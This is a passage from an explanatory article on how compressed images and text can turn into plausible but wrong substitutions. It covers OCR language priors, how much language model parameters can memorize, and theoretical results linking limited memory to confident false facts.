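| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A braking car's lights look unlit; a watch that shows the time looks switched off |
| Geometry | Position, angle or scale | A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | Outlines | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrows on a traffic light become plain round lights |

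A separate flag marks errors that affect symbols, such as digits, letters, road signs or wedding rings. A small change to a symbol can reverse its meaning, while a slightly altered plant is unlikely to matter to anyone. For example, a green arrow lets drivers go in one direction, but a round green light usually lets them go in any.

Most of the errors were in small details, and pictures of one large object on a plain background had fewer errors. Hofer and Böhme found no pattern that would let a viewer predict where an error would occur. Their survey shows that the problem exists and what forms it takes, but they didn't count how often errors occurred.

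CDC was more likely than HiFiC to visibly destroy text. Hofer and Böhme regard this as the safer failure, because a reader is less likely to trust an illegible word. They don't explain the difference. Yang and Mandt point out that CDC's training objective effectively acts like a squared error, which would favour visible damage. CDC's network was also less than a third the size of HiFiC's, so it may have learned less about what letters look like. In either case, a generative decoder does not always produce plausible substitutions, and one that reproduces grass and skin well may still reproduce lettering badly.

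### Reading text from a compressed page

A decoder that has learned language can replace words with other words, as HiFiC did with digits. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a system with such a decoder, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. OCR, or optical character recognition, turns a picture of text into text. DeepSeek-OCR's encoder reduces a picture of a page to a small number of "vision tokens", each a list of numbers, and a language model then writes out the text from those tokens. Wei and colleagues wanted to find out whether pictures could store text compactly for other language models.

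The compression ratio here is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of vision tokens. About 97% of the output was correct at ratios up to 10, and about 60% was correct near 20. Between the shortest and longest pages, precision fell from 96.5% to 59.1% with 64 vision tokens, and from 98.5% to 87.1% with 100. The 60% figure is uncertain because the group of longest pages contained only four. The ratio is not a rate in Shannon's sense, since a vision token can hold far more bits than a text token.

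Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline: longer pages have more complicated layouts, and their print blurs when the system shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels. The decoder writes in text tokens and has a language prior, a learned tendency to produce likely text, so blurred input did not simply lead to blurred output.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much the system depended on that prior. They printed the text of 112 English pages in a plain layout. This alone raised precision with 64 tokens from 84% to 88%, so complicated layouts had caused some of the errors. They then made the text progressively harder to predict. In one version they replaced important words with absurd but similar-looking ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others they swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in a tenth of the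 words. The last version was entirely random letters in groups of two to ten.

| Text on the page | 64 vision tokens | 100 vision tokens | 256 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

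Absurd words lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points with 64 vision tokens and by less than one point with 256. The decoder copied nonsense faithfully when the encoder passed on enough detail, but when little detail came through, it wrote what would normally be there.

The system's errors replaced the text on the page with ordinary English words. In one sentence, Liang and colleagues had changed the name of a periodical from "the Speaker" to "the Squeaker", and the system read it as "Square". The same sentence had "rebound" in place of the original "repeated", and the system wrote "rebroadcast". It turned the scrambled "ayreadl" into "already", which a reader might welcome, though it isn't what was on the page. It turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", which matches neither the page nor the original sentence.

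Random letters produced a different result. The system read "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy" and "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", which look slightly syllabic but aren't words. Apparently no real word was close enough for the prior to supply. In an English article, such strings would count as visible degradation because any reader would recognize them as errors. In a list of serial numbers or passwords, they would be much harder to spot, like a wrong digit in a phone number.

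Other systems were less affected. PaddleOCR-v5, which locates the lines of text and then recognizes their characters in a separate step, scored 94.4% on ordinary text and 89.5% on random letters, which shows that the random letters were legible. Nine of the other systems go from image to text in a single model, as DeepSeek-OCR does, and all nine lost more than PaddleOCR-v5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 98.1% to 46.9%, though it normally uses thousands of vision tokens per page. A prior can therefore override what is on the page even without a shortage of visual detail. The losses varied widely, however, and the larger version of MonkeyOCR fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%.

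Every compressor saves space by exploiting regularities, so it does worse on data without them, as zip does on random bits. DeepSeek-OCR's language prior usually supplied the right word on ordinary pages, where nearly all the single-model systems with more visual detail beat PaddleOCR. The prior does harm where a page contains unusual text, such as names, codes and figures. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy under compression comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". They did not test tables of numbers, which would have been the closest counterpart to Kriesel's scans. Their percentages also don't separate believable errors from garbled ones, so the evidence for substitution comes from the examples.

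A further test put increasing amounts of text into a single image. With 256 vision tokens and 2,500 text tokens, the output was nearly perfect, but "Xingfu Road" had become "Yingxiu Road", a plausible substitution. At 3,000 text tokens, the road became "Kingfisher Road", and the sentence before it was entirely invented. From 3,500 tokens, the system repeated phrases in a loop. At 8,000, it produced an unrelated sentence about a placeholder, and beyond 8,500 it produced only broken formatting code.

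Moderate loss therefore produced believable errors, and more severe loss led to obvious failure. In Zou and colleagues' human ratings of text restored from partial deletions, the errors similarly shifted from wrong facts to missing ones. The final collapse may have little to do with compression, though. Wei and colleagues trained the system on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and three of the four settings tested failed completely at about that length, whether they used 64 vision tokens or 400. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to a limit on how much text one image can carry.

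### When substitution replaces degradation

Five conditions favour plausible substitution over visible degradation. Some rest on proofs, some on observation and some on inference from a few cases.

1. The rate is too low to determine the detail. Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism disappears when compression is lossless, and their digit experiment showed it growing as bits became scarce. But a low rate alone is not enough, as the JPEG and HiFiC versions of the same number show. At very low rates, text systems have also been observed to loop or leave facts out, which readers can notice more easily.

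2. The decoder has a strong prior, or some other supply of ready-made parts. The DeepSeek-OCR tests are the best evidence, since nonsense words came back as real ones while random letters came back as gibberish. This is observed, though only in a handful of printed examples. It is an inference that the prior need not be learned. The Xerox scanners knew nothing about digits in general, but their dictionary of shapes from the same document served the purpose.

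3. The output has to take a valid form. The theory proves this most directly. If the outputs must be indistinguishable from genuine data, the decoder can't show its uncertainty as blur and has to fill the gap with something definite. For text, the step from theory to practice is an inference. A fixed vocabulary does not guarantee valid output, because a model can still spell "u'qtippy" from permitted tokens. What makes errors hard to see is that the model has also learned to produce real words in sensible sentences.

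4. The file has no residual. With an exact residual, the decoder can undo every wrong guess. This is certain from the way a residual works and needs no experiment. A partial residual protects only the details it covers. The absence of a residual doesn't cause a substitution, but it leaves any substitution uncorrected.

5. The decoder can't leave a recognizable blank. For data with bell-shaped distributions, theory proves that perfect realism forbids dropping a component. For photographs, the same conclusion is an inference, since a real street scene has no empty patches where a sign should be. Text is more forgiving, as the many omissions in Zou and colleagues' restored articles show. The blank also has to be distinguishable from genuine content. In Blau and Michaeli's picture of 100 squares, some of the originals really were blank, so a viewer could not tell whether an empty square meant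 "nothing was here" or "the digit was lost".

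## In what sense a language model compresses its training data

People who call a language model a compressor may mean any of three things. Its predictions can help a program store text exactly in fewer bits. Its parameters can hold far less information than its training text contains. While it reads a passage, it may drop details that don't help it predict what comes next. Of these, only the parameters' limited capacity could make a model lose a fact between training and answering, but the other two meanings often come up in the same argument.

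### Storing text exactly

Arithmetic coding turns any program that predicts text into a lossless compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on until the text ends. It then stores a binary number inside the last interval.

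*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the string AIXI. The example model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.6 times as wide as the previous interval. The whole string takes seven bits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover each letter by checking which part contains the stored number.

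Predictable text leaves a wide interval, and a few binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. A symbol with probability p costs about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. The cost of a whole passage is roughly

Σ −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

This sum is also the log-loss, which pretraining minimizes. A model that gets better at predicting its training text therefore gets better at compressing text of that kind.

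Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. But these figures exclude the size of the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which brings the total to 14,008% of the original. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million parameters, reduced the text to 17.7% of its size, including the model itself.

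Newer systems compress text well with smaller models. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a model of 135 million parameters with several simple predictors and compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.74% of its original size. At two bytes each, however, the parameters would take up 270 megabytes, more than the original text.

None of this shows that a model has lost any information, because the decoder can use the coded bits to recover every character of a text, even one that was never in the training data.

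### Decoding without the extra bits

Suppose a biography in the training data gives an engineer's birth year as 1926, and the trained model assigns that year a probability of 1/8. An arithmetic coder needs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits to record the year, and the decoder uses those bits to recover 1926 exactly. The 3 bits are a residual, like the difference image that restores a 6 where the compressor reused the image of an 8.

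A chatbot answering from its parameters doesn't have those bits. If it samples from the model's probabilities, it always produces a well-formed sentence with a definite year, but the year is right one time in eight. This is mathematically the same as giving the arithmetic decoder random bits instead of the coded ones.

Some programs always choose the most likely year instead. If 1928 has a probability of 1/4 and no other year has a higher probability, such a program answers 1928 every time, much as Kriesel's WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors on every scan. If 1926 were the most likely year, the program would be right every time, even though the model still gave 1926 a probability of only 1/8. A repeated answer therefore does not prove that the model has stored the fact well.

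How bad the output looks depends on the predictor. Delétang and colleagues also ran compressors in reverse to generate the right half of photographs from the left half. Neither gzip nor Chinchilla produced a coherent picture, but gzip's output looked much noisier than Chinchilla's.

The example also shows how to measure what the parameters contribute. If the engineer could have been born in any of 128 equally likely years, recording the year without a model would take 7 bits. With the model it takes 3, so the parameters supply the other 4. Some of those 4 bits may come from general patterns, since the engineer's career would narrow down the year even for a model that had never seen the biography. If such a model gave 1926 a probability of 1/32, recording the year would take 5 bits, 2 more than with the original model, and only those 2 bits would be memory of the biography. *How much do language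 models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) defines memorization by this kind of subtraction.

### How much the parameters can hold

Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimate the size of the text at about 7 terabytes. That looks too low, because it allows less than four bits per token. At four characters per token, the text would take up about 60 terabytes. Even 7 terabytes is more than 200 times the size of the parameters.

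The size of a model's parameters on disk is a poor measure of how much information they can store. Researchers measure this capacity by training models on artificial data whose information content they can calculate.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Together with gender, these details amounted to 47.6 bits per person. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on the biographies, presenting each fact 1,000 times. They then used the probabilities the models gave to the correct details to calculate the minimum number of bits the parameters had to contain. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

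The models stored about 1 bit per parameter when facts appeared only 100 times. When useless text outweighed useful text by seven to one, capacity for these facts fell by a factor of 20, though marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half.

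Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern to learn. As they added strings, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts their models stored, though the models also had to learn the English sentences around them, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token. Learning the wording does take up capacity. When each person had a single fixed biography, Allen-Zhu and Li's models partly memorized its phrasing and stored less factual information. The reduction was small, so wording probably explains only part of the gap.

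Longer training doesn't account for the gap either. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. For the larger datasets, the smallest models that recalled every fact stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. They point to vocabulary as one difference, since they gave every entity its own token while both earlier teams used a fixed vocabulary.

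Basareh and colleagues also question whether capacity grows in proportion to model size. When they didn't count the table that assigns numbers to each token, the number of parameters needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts. However, that table held 99% of the parameters in their largest test. The experiment also didn't test whether the same growth occurs in commercial models, which have a fixed vocabulary.

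Another experiment with random data, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), arrived at only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the range, but the spread of results suggests treating any single figure as a rough guide. Applied to 8 billion parameters, the measurements give:

| Experiment | Data | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters |
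|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 gigabyte |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.04–2.19 | 2.0–2.2 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |

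At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. Even if the 7 terabytes of text could be compressed to 8.3% of its size, as Wikipedia was with Chinchilla, about 580 gigabytes would remain, or 160 times the model's capacity. Repeated web pages would compress further, and the capacity estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models, but neither is likely to make enough difference for the parameters to contain the whole text.

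A language model may still have room for a great many facts. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data takes 16 bits, so 2 gigabytes could hold a billion of them, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The estimate assumes that this text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they believe but did not measure. It also assumes that each fact appears often enough in training, which is unlikely for most facts on the Web.

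### What a model drops while reading

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, its representation. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that training is a form of lossy compression because models learn to leave out of these lists whatever doesn't help prediction. Their measure comes from a theory known as the information bottleneck. If X is the text up to the current token, Y the text that follows and Z the representation, the best representation minimizes

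I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

I(X; Z) is the number of bits the representation contains about the earlier text, and I(Y; Z) is the number it contains about the later text. The weight β sets how much extra detail is worth keeping for a better prediction. Conklin and colleagues rate models by the ratio I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z), which approaches 1 when nearly everything the model keeps is useful for prediction.

The theory predicts that representations first gain information about what comes next and later shed information about what came before. Conklin and colleagues found this pattern in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2. The 1-billion version went through the first phase but then drifted slightly away from the ideal. Across 47 models, those with a higher ratio of information about later text to information about earlier text tended to have better average scores on six benchmarks,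 with a correlation of 0.52. Information about later text alone did not correlate significantly with the scores.

These are rough measurements. Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web text and estimated how widely the representations spread around 100 random directions. They say the results are useful for comparing models but are not the true amounts of information. The estimates cover at most four tokens of context, though the samples were up to 512 tokens long. Their claim that models compress the Internet optimally goes well beyond what these measurements support.

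Research on earlier neural networks also gave mixed results. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2018 study using handwritten digits found no compression phase in networks with a common type of artificial neuron, but a 2019 study found one when the task included irrelevant information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pass each layer's input along to the next, which tends to preserve detail.

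Even if Conklin and colleagues are right, they have measured only what happens to the passage a model is reading. If the model's representation of that passage drops a year, that might explain an error in a summary of the passage, but it wouldn't show whether the model had stored the year in its parameters during training.

### Juice concentrate instead of a blurry picture

In *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to Chiang's comparison. There are many ways to write a good encyclopedia article on a topic, and Fortnow treats the existing article as one of them, picked at random. In his analogy, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds new randomness. The model doesn't need to recreate the original article if it can write another that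 explains the topic equally well.

Fortnow makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a text x. One can split the description of x into a program p, which describes a set of m possible texts, and a number that says which of them is x:

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. An ideal generator would keep p and pick a member of the set at random. No algorithm can find the best p in every case, so Fortnow expects real systems to make mistakes.

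But even an ideal generator could get the engineer's birth year wrong. In a set of eight biographies that differ only in that year, specifying the true one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as before. Losing those bits would be harmless if the texts differed only in wording, but here seven of the eight are false. Fortnow's comparison therefore works well for style but badly for random facts, which cannot be worked out from other facts. In a related point, a reader replied under the post that the "original picture" in Chiang's analogy is the knowledge in the training data, not its exact bytes.

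### Texts recalled word for word

Chiang's imaginary program loses the exact quotations, but real models can reproduce some texts almost perfectly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where the parameters contain a text in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. A long match between the output and the text is good evidence of both. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or come from the prompt.

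In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the larger collection that contained the books, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it regenerated the book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the model's training, and only its copyright notice and some popular quotations registered as memorized.

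The same can happen with commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered almost the entire text of some books from one model, though most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

This shows that training loses more of some texts than of others, which is consistent with lossy compression. A 300-page novel is less than a megabyte of plain text, and 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each could hold 17.5 gigabytes. A model can therefore store some books in full if it stores very little of others. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since the passages that several companies' models had memorized were often famous quotations with many copies online. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from two other companies had memorized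 4% and 6%.

Near-perfect recall can still include substitutions. In the regenerated Harry Potter text, most differences were in spacing and capital letters, but "Mum" had also become "Mom", perhaps under the influence of another edition. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Changing a comma would count as one edit, and changing a name might too.

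### Answers that were never in the data

Language models can also give correct answers that were not in their training data. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum in training. An ordinary decoder only rebuilds what an encoder stored, so this seems to count against the comparison.

The usual reply is that a rule stores many cases compactly. Basareh and colleagues tested this with relations such as "sibling of", where one fact implies its reverse. For datasets of at least 360 facts, memorizing one that contained such pairs required a smaller model than memorizing one whose facts were all random.

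Morris and colleagues found something similar with real text. Once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and predicted unseen text better. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store passages separately has to use what the passages have in common. With the largest datasets, from which they had removed duplicates, models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the completions that looked like recall came from general patterns.

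This reply stretches the idea of compression a long way. If every rule a model learns counts as compression, calling the model a compressor does little to explain why it makes a particular error, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The comparison is more informative for random facts, because a model can't use a rule to work out a birthday that its parameters don't contain.

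## Why limited memory can produce confident false facts

A model that lacks the memory for all the facts in its training data could forget some of them and say that it doesn't know, so it is less obvious why it would confidently state false ones. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, in a simplified setting, confident errors are the kind that need the least memory, so even a perfectly trained system would make them. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) study a system that has to answer every question, and calculate how often it must give wrong answers about facts it has already seen.

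### Recognizing facts with too little memory

Guo and Li start from an old problem in computer science, in which a program has to recognize the items on a long list but has no room to store the list. A Bloom filter, invented in 1970, does this with a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item on the list, the program computes several positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item later, it computes the positions again and accepts the item if all those bits are 1. The filter never rejects an item on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because items on the list have already set the same bits. This happens more often when the filter has less memory.

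Guo and Li treat a language model as a more flexible filter. They consider a large set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a possible birthday. A small number of these claims, chosen at random, are facts. Training gives the model every fact, labelled as true, and samples of the other claims, labelled as false. The trained model then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is a fact.

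Two assumptions simplify the problem. All the facts are random facts, and the world is "closed", meaning that every claim outside the list of facts counts as false. The model has seen every fact, so missing coverage can't cause errors. That leaves the memory budget, the number of bits the trained parameters contain about which claims are facts.

### The cheapest errors

When facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the smallest possible memory budget per fact is a quantity called the KL divergence:

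KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) · log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

Here μ_K(x) is the share of facts that get the score x, and μ_N(x) is the share of false claims that get it. The sum runs over all scores. If facts and false claims get each score equally often, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. The divergence is infinite if facts get a score that no false claim gets.

Which scores are best depends on how training penalizes errors. The usual penalty is log-loss, which is −ln x for a fact with the score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim. A score of 0.99 costs only 0.01 if the claim is a fact but 4.6 if it is false. One might expect such a steep penalty to push doubtful claims towards middling scores, the counterpart of a grey smudge in an image. Guo and Li prove that the best solution looks quite different, and that there is only one for given levels of loss:

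- Every fact gets the same score, x*.
- A fraction q* of the false claims also gets x*.
- All other false claims get 0.

The formula shows why. Its sum counts only scores that facts receive. A false claim with a middling score that no fact shares adds to the loss and saves no memory, so it might as well get 0. A false claim saves memory only when it has the same score as the facts. And because all the facts have the score x*, the sum has a single term, log₂(1/q*). With b bits of memory per fact, therefore,

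q* = 2^(−b)

Each extra bit per fact halves the fraction of false claims that get the same high score as facts. With 10 bits per fact, 1 false claim in 1,024 gets that score. Suppose there are a million plausible claims and 100 of them are facts. All 100 facts get the high score, but so do about 976 of the 999,900 false claims. Even with this low error rate, about nine out of ten high-scoring claims are false. With 5 bits per fact, about 31,000 false claims would get the high score.

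Recording exactly which 100 of a million plausible claims are true takes about 14.7 bits per fact, and a model with that much memory need not make any errors. Each doubling of the number of plausible claims adds about one bit per fact. The theorem lets that number grow without limit, so the memory needed to avoid all false claims becomes infinite.

Memory alone determines q*, but the score x* also depends on how heavily training weighs the two kinds of error. If the average loss on facts counts as much as the average loss on false claims, the best score is 1/(1 + q*), or 0.999 at 10 bits. If each of the million claims counted equally, the false ones would dominate the loss, and the best score would be 100/1,076, or about 0.09, which is the true share of facts among the claims with that score. The shortage of memory therefore makes some false claims indistinguishable from facts, but the model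 becomes confident about both only when the training mix is rich in facts.

### Why a threshold on the score does not help

At the optimum, the 100 facts and the 976 false claims all have exactly the same score, x*, so accepting only claims that score above some threshold would either accept all of them or reject all of them.

A system trained with a different aim can still trade one error for the other. Guo and Li also worked out the minimum memory for a plain yes-or-no decision. If the system rejects a fraction r of the facts and accepts a fraction f of the false claims, it needs at least

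(1 − r) · log₂((1 − r)/f) + r · log₂(r/(1 − f))

bits per fact. In the example, a system with the same 10 bits per fact that gives up on 10 of the 100 facts could reduce the number of accepted false claims from 976 to roughly 300. It would do this by using its memory for the other 90 facts.

This minimum applies to any way of deciding that relies on the same memory, including a cut-off on the model's probabilities or a chain of checking steps. Moving the cut-off can therefore trade false answers for refusals, but only more information can reduce both. Guo and Li say this is why looking facts up in external documents works, since the facts no longer have to fit in the parameters.

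### Tests on small and pretrained models

In the first experiment, Guo and Li drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and called them facts. They trained three small transformers, with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, to tell these strings from other random strings. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new false strings.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li left those parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters whose size depends on a setting called rank. The 10,000 facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They made false ISBNs by keeping the first four digits of real ones, randomizing the next eight and recalculating the final check digit.

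| Model | Facts | Trainable parameters | Information used, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | 15,145 random strings | 8,767 to 33,085 | about 12% more |
| Qwen3.5-2B with adapter | 10,000 random numbers | 208,896 | 14–22% more |
| Qwen3.5-2B with adapter | 10,000 ISBNs | 104,448 or 208,896 | 14–22% more |

The last column compares the KL divergence between a model's scores for facts and false claims with the smallest divergence that would allow the same average losses. The models came fairly close to that minimum, and their scores had roughly the predicted shape. Most false claims scored near 0, but some scored as high as the facts.

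The match wasn't perfect. When training put little weight on facts, both groups of scores spread out, and a threshold could partly separate them. Putting more weight on facts made the models recognize more of them but also accept many more false claims. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasize rejecting false claims.

All these models had very little memory, storing only about one to four bits per fact. An exact list would have taken about 58 bits per string or 31 bits per random number. The theory predicts that about half of all false claims will pass at one bit per fact, and about a sixteenth at four bits. The experiments don't show whether the theory still holds for real models at 10 or 20 bits per fact, where fewer false claims would pass.

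The theory also assumes that facts are rare. When facts made up 30% of all possible strings, the small transformers used 40–45% more information than the minimum, compared with 12–20% more when facts made up 0.3%. Guo and Li also give 0.3% as the share in their main experiment, although 15,145 strings are a far smaller fraction of the 26¹⁵ possible ones.

Pretraining made Qwen3.5-2B learn faster but brought it no closer to the minimum. Guo and Li see this as a sign that general knowledge doesn't change the trade-off. The ISBN test is weak evidence for that, because they gave the false ISBNs valid check digits and the same prefixes as the real ones, so knowledge of the format could hardly have helped the model. A false claim that contradicts other facts a model has learned, such as a birth date later than the person's wedding, would be easier to reject.

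### From judging claims to answering questions

The theorem is about judging claims that someone else supplies, but the birthday example suggests how limited memory could also lead a chatbot to produce false ones. A century has about 36,500 dates, and only one is a given person's birthday. With 10 bits per fact, the true date would share its score with about 36 false dates. A model that picked one of these 37 dates would usually substitute a plausible false date for the true one. If it compared all the dates first, it could detect the tie and abstain, but it would then withhold the true date as well.

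Proofs about generation guarantee much less than this. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) present an inequality by Kalai and colleagues that turns a text generator into a judge. The judge calls a text valid if the model's probability of producing it exceeds 1/|E|, where E is the set of erroneous texts and V the set of valid ones. Then

generation error ≥ 2 · judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. The judging test consists of half valid texts and half random errors. In the example with a million claims, a judge with 10 bits per fact could accept every fact and 1 in 1,024 false claims, for an error rate of 1 in 2,048. The inequality then guarantees that just under 0.1% of generated claims are false. Actual rates can be much higher, but this argument doesn't prove that they are.

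Pretraining also differs from Guo and Li's training, which included false claims labelled as false. It mostly rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this more usual kind of training in *How do language models learn facts* by training a 44-million-parameter model to complete biographies of invented people. At first the model learned only how common each birthplace or employer was, and its predictions for any individual followed those frequencies. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data.

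The model therefore became falsely confident as it gained knowledge, much as the theorem would suggest. But Zucchet and colleagues also found that the model was, on the whole, less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so a confidence threshold could have filtered out some of the errors. The complete overlap that Guo and Li predict applies to a model that makes the best possible use of its memory, and an ordinary model may leave more of a difference between the two groups.

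The closed world is another simplification. Many true facts are missing from a real model's training data, and accepting one of them by luck counts as an error under the theorem. The theorem's false claims are also a random sample of all possible ones, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a rumour or a half-remembered name choose claims that resemble the truth. The fraction q* is therefore not an estimate of how often a chatbot's answers are wrong.

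### Wrong answers about facts the system has seen

Wang and colleagues drop the task of judging claims. In their model there are N questions, and each has one of K equally likely answers. A system sees the answers to M of the questions, stores at most B bits about them, and then has to answer all N without looking anything up. Its error rate E is at least

E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

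The first term covers the questions the system has seen. B/M is the number of bits per seen fact, and δ* is the lowest error rate that this number allows. The second term accounts for missing coverage. The system can only guess the answer to a question it has never seen, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

To calculate δ*, Wang and colleagues use a standard result from rate-distortion theory. To answer a fraction D of the seen questions wrongly, and no more, a system needs at least

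R(D) = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D · log₂(K − 1)

bits per fact, where h₂(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per fact. A memory of 160 bits can then hold 48 facts exactly. For 5,000 questions, the lowest possible error rates are as follows.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on seen facts | Errors on all 5,000 questions |
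|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the system is given more facts, each one becomes less reliable, but the total number of errors falls. A system that stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the rest would answer about 543 questions correctly, while one that spread its memory over all 5,000 facts would answer about 845. So if training counts only right answers, it favours spreading memory over all the facts, even though no single answer can then be trusted.

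This explains wrong recall, but it can't explain why a system answers when it should abstain, because the model has no way to abstain. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider what would happen if it could. The system that stores 48 exact facts could answer only questions about those facts and never be wrong, but it would decline 99% of the questions.

That solution generously assumes that the system can identify which questions it has seen without using any memory to do so. Recording which 50 of 5,000 questions were in the training data would take about 400 bits, far more than the 160 available. Guo and Li's theorem addresses the memory needed to tell the familiar from the unfamiliar. Their system can reject any claim, but it still accepts false ones because identifying what to reject also takes memory.

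### Adding facts to language models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by inventing names, giving each a random digit from 0 to 9, and training adapters to recall the digits. Every fact appeared in two differently worded sentences. For Qwen3-8B, the model they tested most, they trained on each sentence ten times. The table shows how often this model then gave the wrong digit for a name it had seen. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

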